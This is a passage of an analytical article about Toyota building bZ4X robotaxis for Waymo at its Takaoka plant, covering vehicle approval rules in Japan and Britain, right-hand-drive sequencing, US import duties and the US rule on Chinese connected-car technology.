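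A robotaxi built entirely at Takaoka has an easier route to type approval than one upfitted elsewhere in Japan. If Toyota adds the equipment before its own final inspection, it can ask the ministry to approve the robotaxi as a version of the bZ4X, and then certify each one as it comes off the line. An ordinary bZ4X leaves the plant under Toyota's existing approval, but once a workshop adds a roof unit, extra computers and a self-driving system, the certificate no longer matches the car, and an inspector has to examine the modified car.

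Type approval depends on a fixed design and on control over how workers build it, so a well-run upfitting plant might be able to qualify. Toyota might also choose not to apply until the design had settled. Individual examination is workable for a small fleet. If each examination takes an hour, inspecting 1,000 robotaxis a year would take four hours per working day. Inspecting 10,000 would take 40 hours a day, or five inspection lanes working full shifts. Type approval would therefore save little effort on the test cars of 2027, but a great deal if Takaoka ever built robotaxis in the thousands.

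The robotaxis may also need further approval after they leave the plant. Waymo regularly changes its software, and since late 2020 Japanese law has required permission for some software changes that affect an automated driving system. The companies haven't said how they will divide the work of getting approvals, or whether they have applied for any approval for the bZ4X robotaxi.

### London and the Automated Vehicles Act

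Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would offer rides in London in 2026, and began testing there with specialists behind the wheel. A year later, Reuters still listed London among its planned cities. The Chinese report of 3 December puts the number of cities Waymo serves at 15. Waymo already served that many in the United States in October, so London evidently hadn't opened to the public by the time of the report. Hong recalls that Waymo linked its February fundraising to opening in more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By autumn it had opened in about nine more, all in the United States.

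Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the main parts depend on regulations that take years to write. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It also decided to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

The pilots use a permit that the Act created for automated passenger services. It exempts the operator from taxi, private hire and bus laws written for human drivers. In return, the operator has to satisfy the government that the service will be safe, and report on how well it serves older and disabled passengers. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Californian cities don't have this say, because the state regulates robotaxis. A permit lasts five years at most, and the government can attach conditions, such as a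 limit on the area or the number of vehicles.

Once the full Act is in force, the vehicle will need authorisation as self-driving. Its system must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the car drives. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Waymo seems the natural choice for both roles for a bZ4X, because it develops the software and runs the service. Toyota would still have to obtain ordinary vehicle approval.

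Because the bZ4X isn't due in Britain until after 2027, it is more likely to arrive under the permanent system than under the pilots, provided the government keeps to its timetable. By then Waymo would have had time to gain experience in London with other cars, which could help. But London's first robotaxis could already have filled the depots and reached the number of vehicles the permits allow.

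Under British approval rules, factory installation differs less from upfitting than it might seem, because a vehicle can be approved in stages. The carmaker obtains approval for the base vehicle, and another company then obtains approval for the conversion. Ambulances and motorhomes are commonly approved in a similar way. Building the whole car at Takaoka would put the work under one manufacturer, but an upfitter could also avoid having each car examined.

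### Right-hand drive first

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Reuters the companies will start with markets that use right-hand-drive cars. Toyota's executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima said of left-hand-drive cars that the companies would first gain experience in Japan. These remarks explain the order in the release better than the release itself does.

Herger names ten countries outside the United States that Waymo plans to enter: Canada, England, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland. Only England, Japan and Singapore drive on the left, so Singapore would be a logical third market for the Takaoka car after Japan and England, though neither company has named it as one.

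The side the steering wheel is on still matters in a robotaxi, because specialists sit behind it during testing and depot workers have to move cars that won't drive themselves. The headlights also have to suit the side of the road the car uses, because dipped beams point slightly towards the nearer edge to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. Toyota already builds the ordinary bZ4X in left- and right-hand drive, so a left-hand-drive robotaxi wouldn't require a new car. It would still need another set of cable routes, instructions and approvals, so it makes sense to get one version working first.

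The order does reverse Waymo's own experience, since traffic drives on the right in all 15 of its current cities. Most of its driverless miles therefore provide little evidence about maneuvers such as turning right across oncoming traffic in London.

### American duties

The phrase "other Waymo-serviced markets" in Toyota's release could include the United States, where Waymo runs its public service, but neither company has announced that the bZ4X will operate there or named a city or date. Trade rules give Waymo reasons to source its American fleet elsewhere.

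The United States charges a 15% tariff on Japanese cars under a trade agreement that took effect in September 2025. For several months before that, the rate was 27.5%. U.S. car tariffs have changed often since the start of 2025, so the rate could be different by the time a robotaxi from Takaoka is ready to ship.

Factory installation makes the duty larger. Customs officials charge duty on the value of the goods when they arrive. Under American rules, that value generally includes parts that the buyer supplied to the manufacturer. Suppose a base vehicle costs $40,000 and its kit $20,000. If Waymo imports the base vehicle and installs the kit in Mesa, the duty is $6,000. If the car arrives from Takaoka with the kit inside, the duty is $9,000. The additional $3,000 would cancel most of the $5,000 that factory installation might save. With a kit worth $85,000, the highest published estimate,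 the additional duty would be $12,750, which is more than the saving.

The real difference would probably be smaller, because kit parts imported to Mesa may also attract duty, and customs rules can reduce the duty on American-made parts that return inside a finished product. Even so, duties favour shipping prepared cars to the United States without the kit, as Waymo already does with the Ojai.

Duty rates are much higher on the Ojai because Zeekr builds it in China. The United States raised its special duty on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024 and added 25% on most imported cars in 2025, on top of a basic 2.5%. If all three apply, the duty on a $38,000 car is about $48,000. Shipping the cars stripped down doesn't necessarily reduce the rate, because an unfinished car can still count as a car. Waymo hasn't published how much duty it pays.

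Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5 in Georgia, so there is no duty on the finished base vehicle, though some of its parts come from abroad.

### The rule on Chinese connected-car technology

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, which communicate with outside networks. Officials were concerned that a foreign government could use such technology to collect data or interfere with vehicles. The rule applies to software for communications or automated driving from model year 2027, and to communications hardware from model year 2030. It also restricts American sales of connected cars by makers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build the cars in the United States.

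The rule affects the Ojai because Zeekr belongs to Geely. Waymo adds the self-driving system itself in Arizona, so it can reasonably argue that the sensitive technology is American. Most of the Ojais imported by August 2026 had arrived that year, so the rule hadn't stopped the supply by then. The risk is greater for later model years, and depends largely on whether the department regards the base vehicle as a connected car in its own right and whether it grants exceptions, which the rule permits.

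Neither Toyota nor Hyundai is under Chinese control, so the rule doesn't restrict either as a carmaker. Both still have to check their suppliers, because the rule can also cover a Chinese communications module in a Japanese car. The bZ4X robotaxis that Pony.ai runs in Guangzhou are nearly the same Toyota model, but they couldn't be added to American roads because a Chinese company develops their driving software.

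| | Toyota bZ4X | Zeekr Ojai | Hyundai Ioniq 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle built in | Japan | China | United States |
| US duty on the base vehicle | 15% | Up to 127.5% | None |
| Kit already inside at the US border | Yes, if from Takaoka | No | No |
| Carmaker under Chinese control | No | Yes | No |
| Stage in the US | Nothing announced | Public service | Testing |

If Washington cut off the Ojai, Waymo would need roughly 12,000 to 16,000 other cars to reach a fleet of 20,000. The Ioniq 5 would be a better candidate than the bZ4X because it has no import duty, already has left-hand drive, and is already being tested by Waymo on American roads. A Takaoka car would become attractive mainly if Hyundai couldn't build enough Ioniq 5s, or if the Mesa plant couldn't fit the kits fast enough and Waymo was willing to pay duty on a finished robotaxi to avoid the wait.
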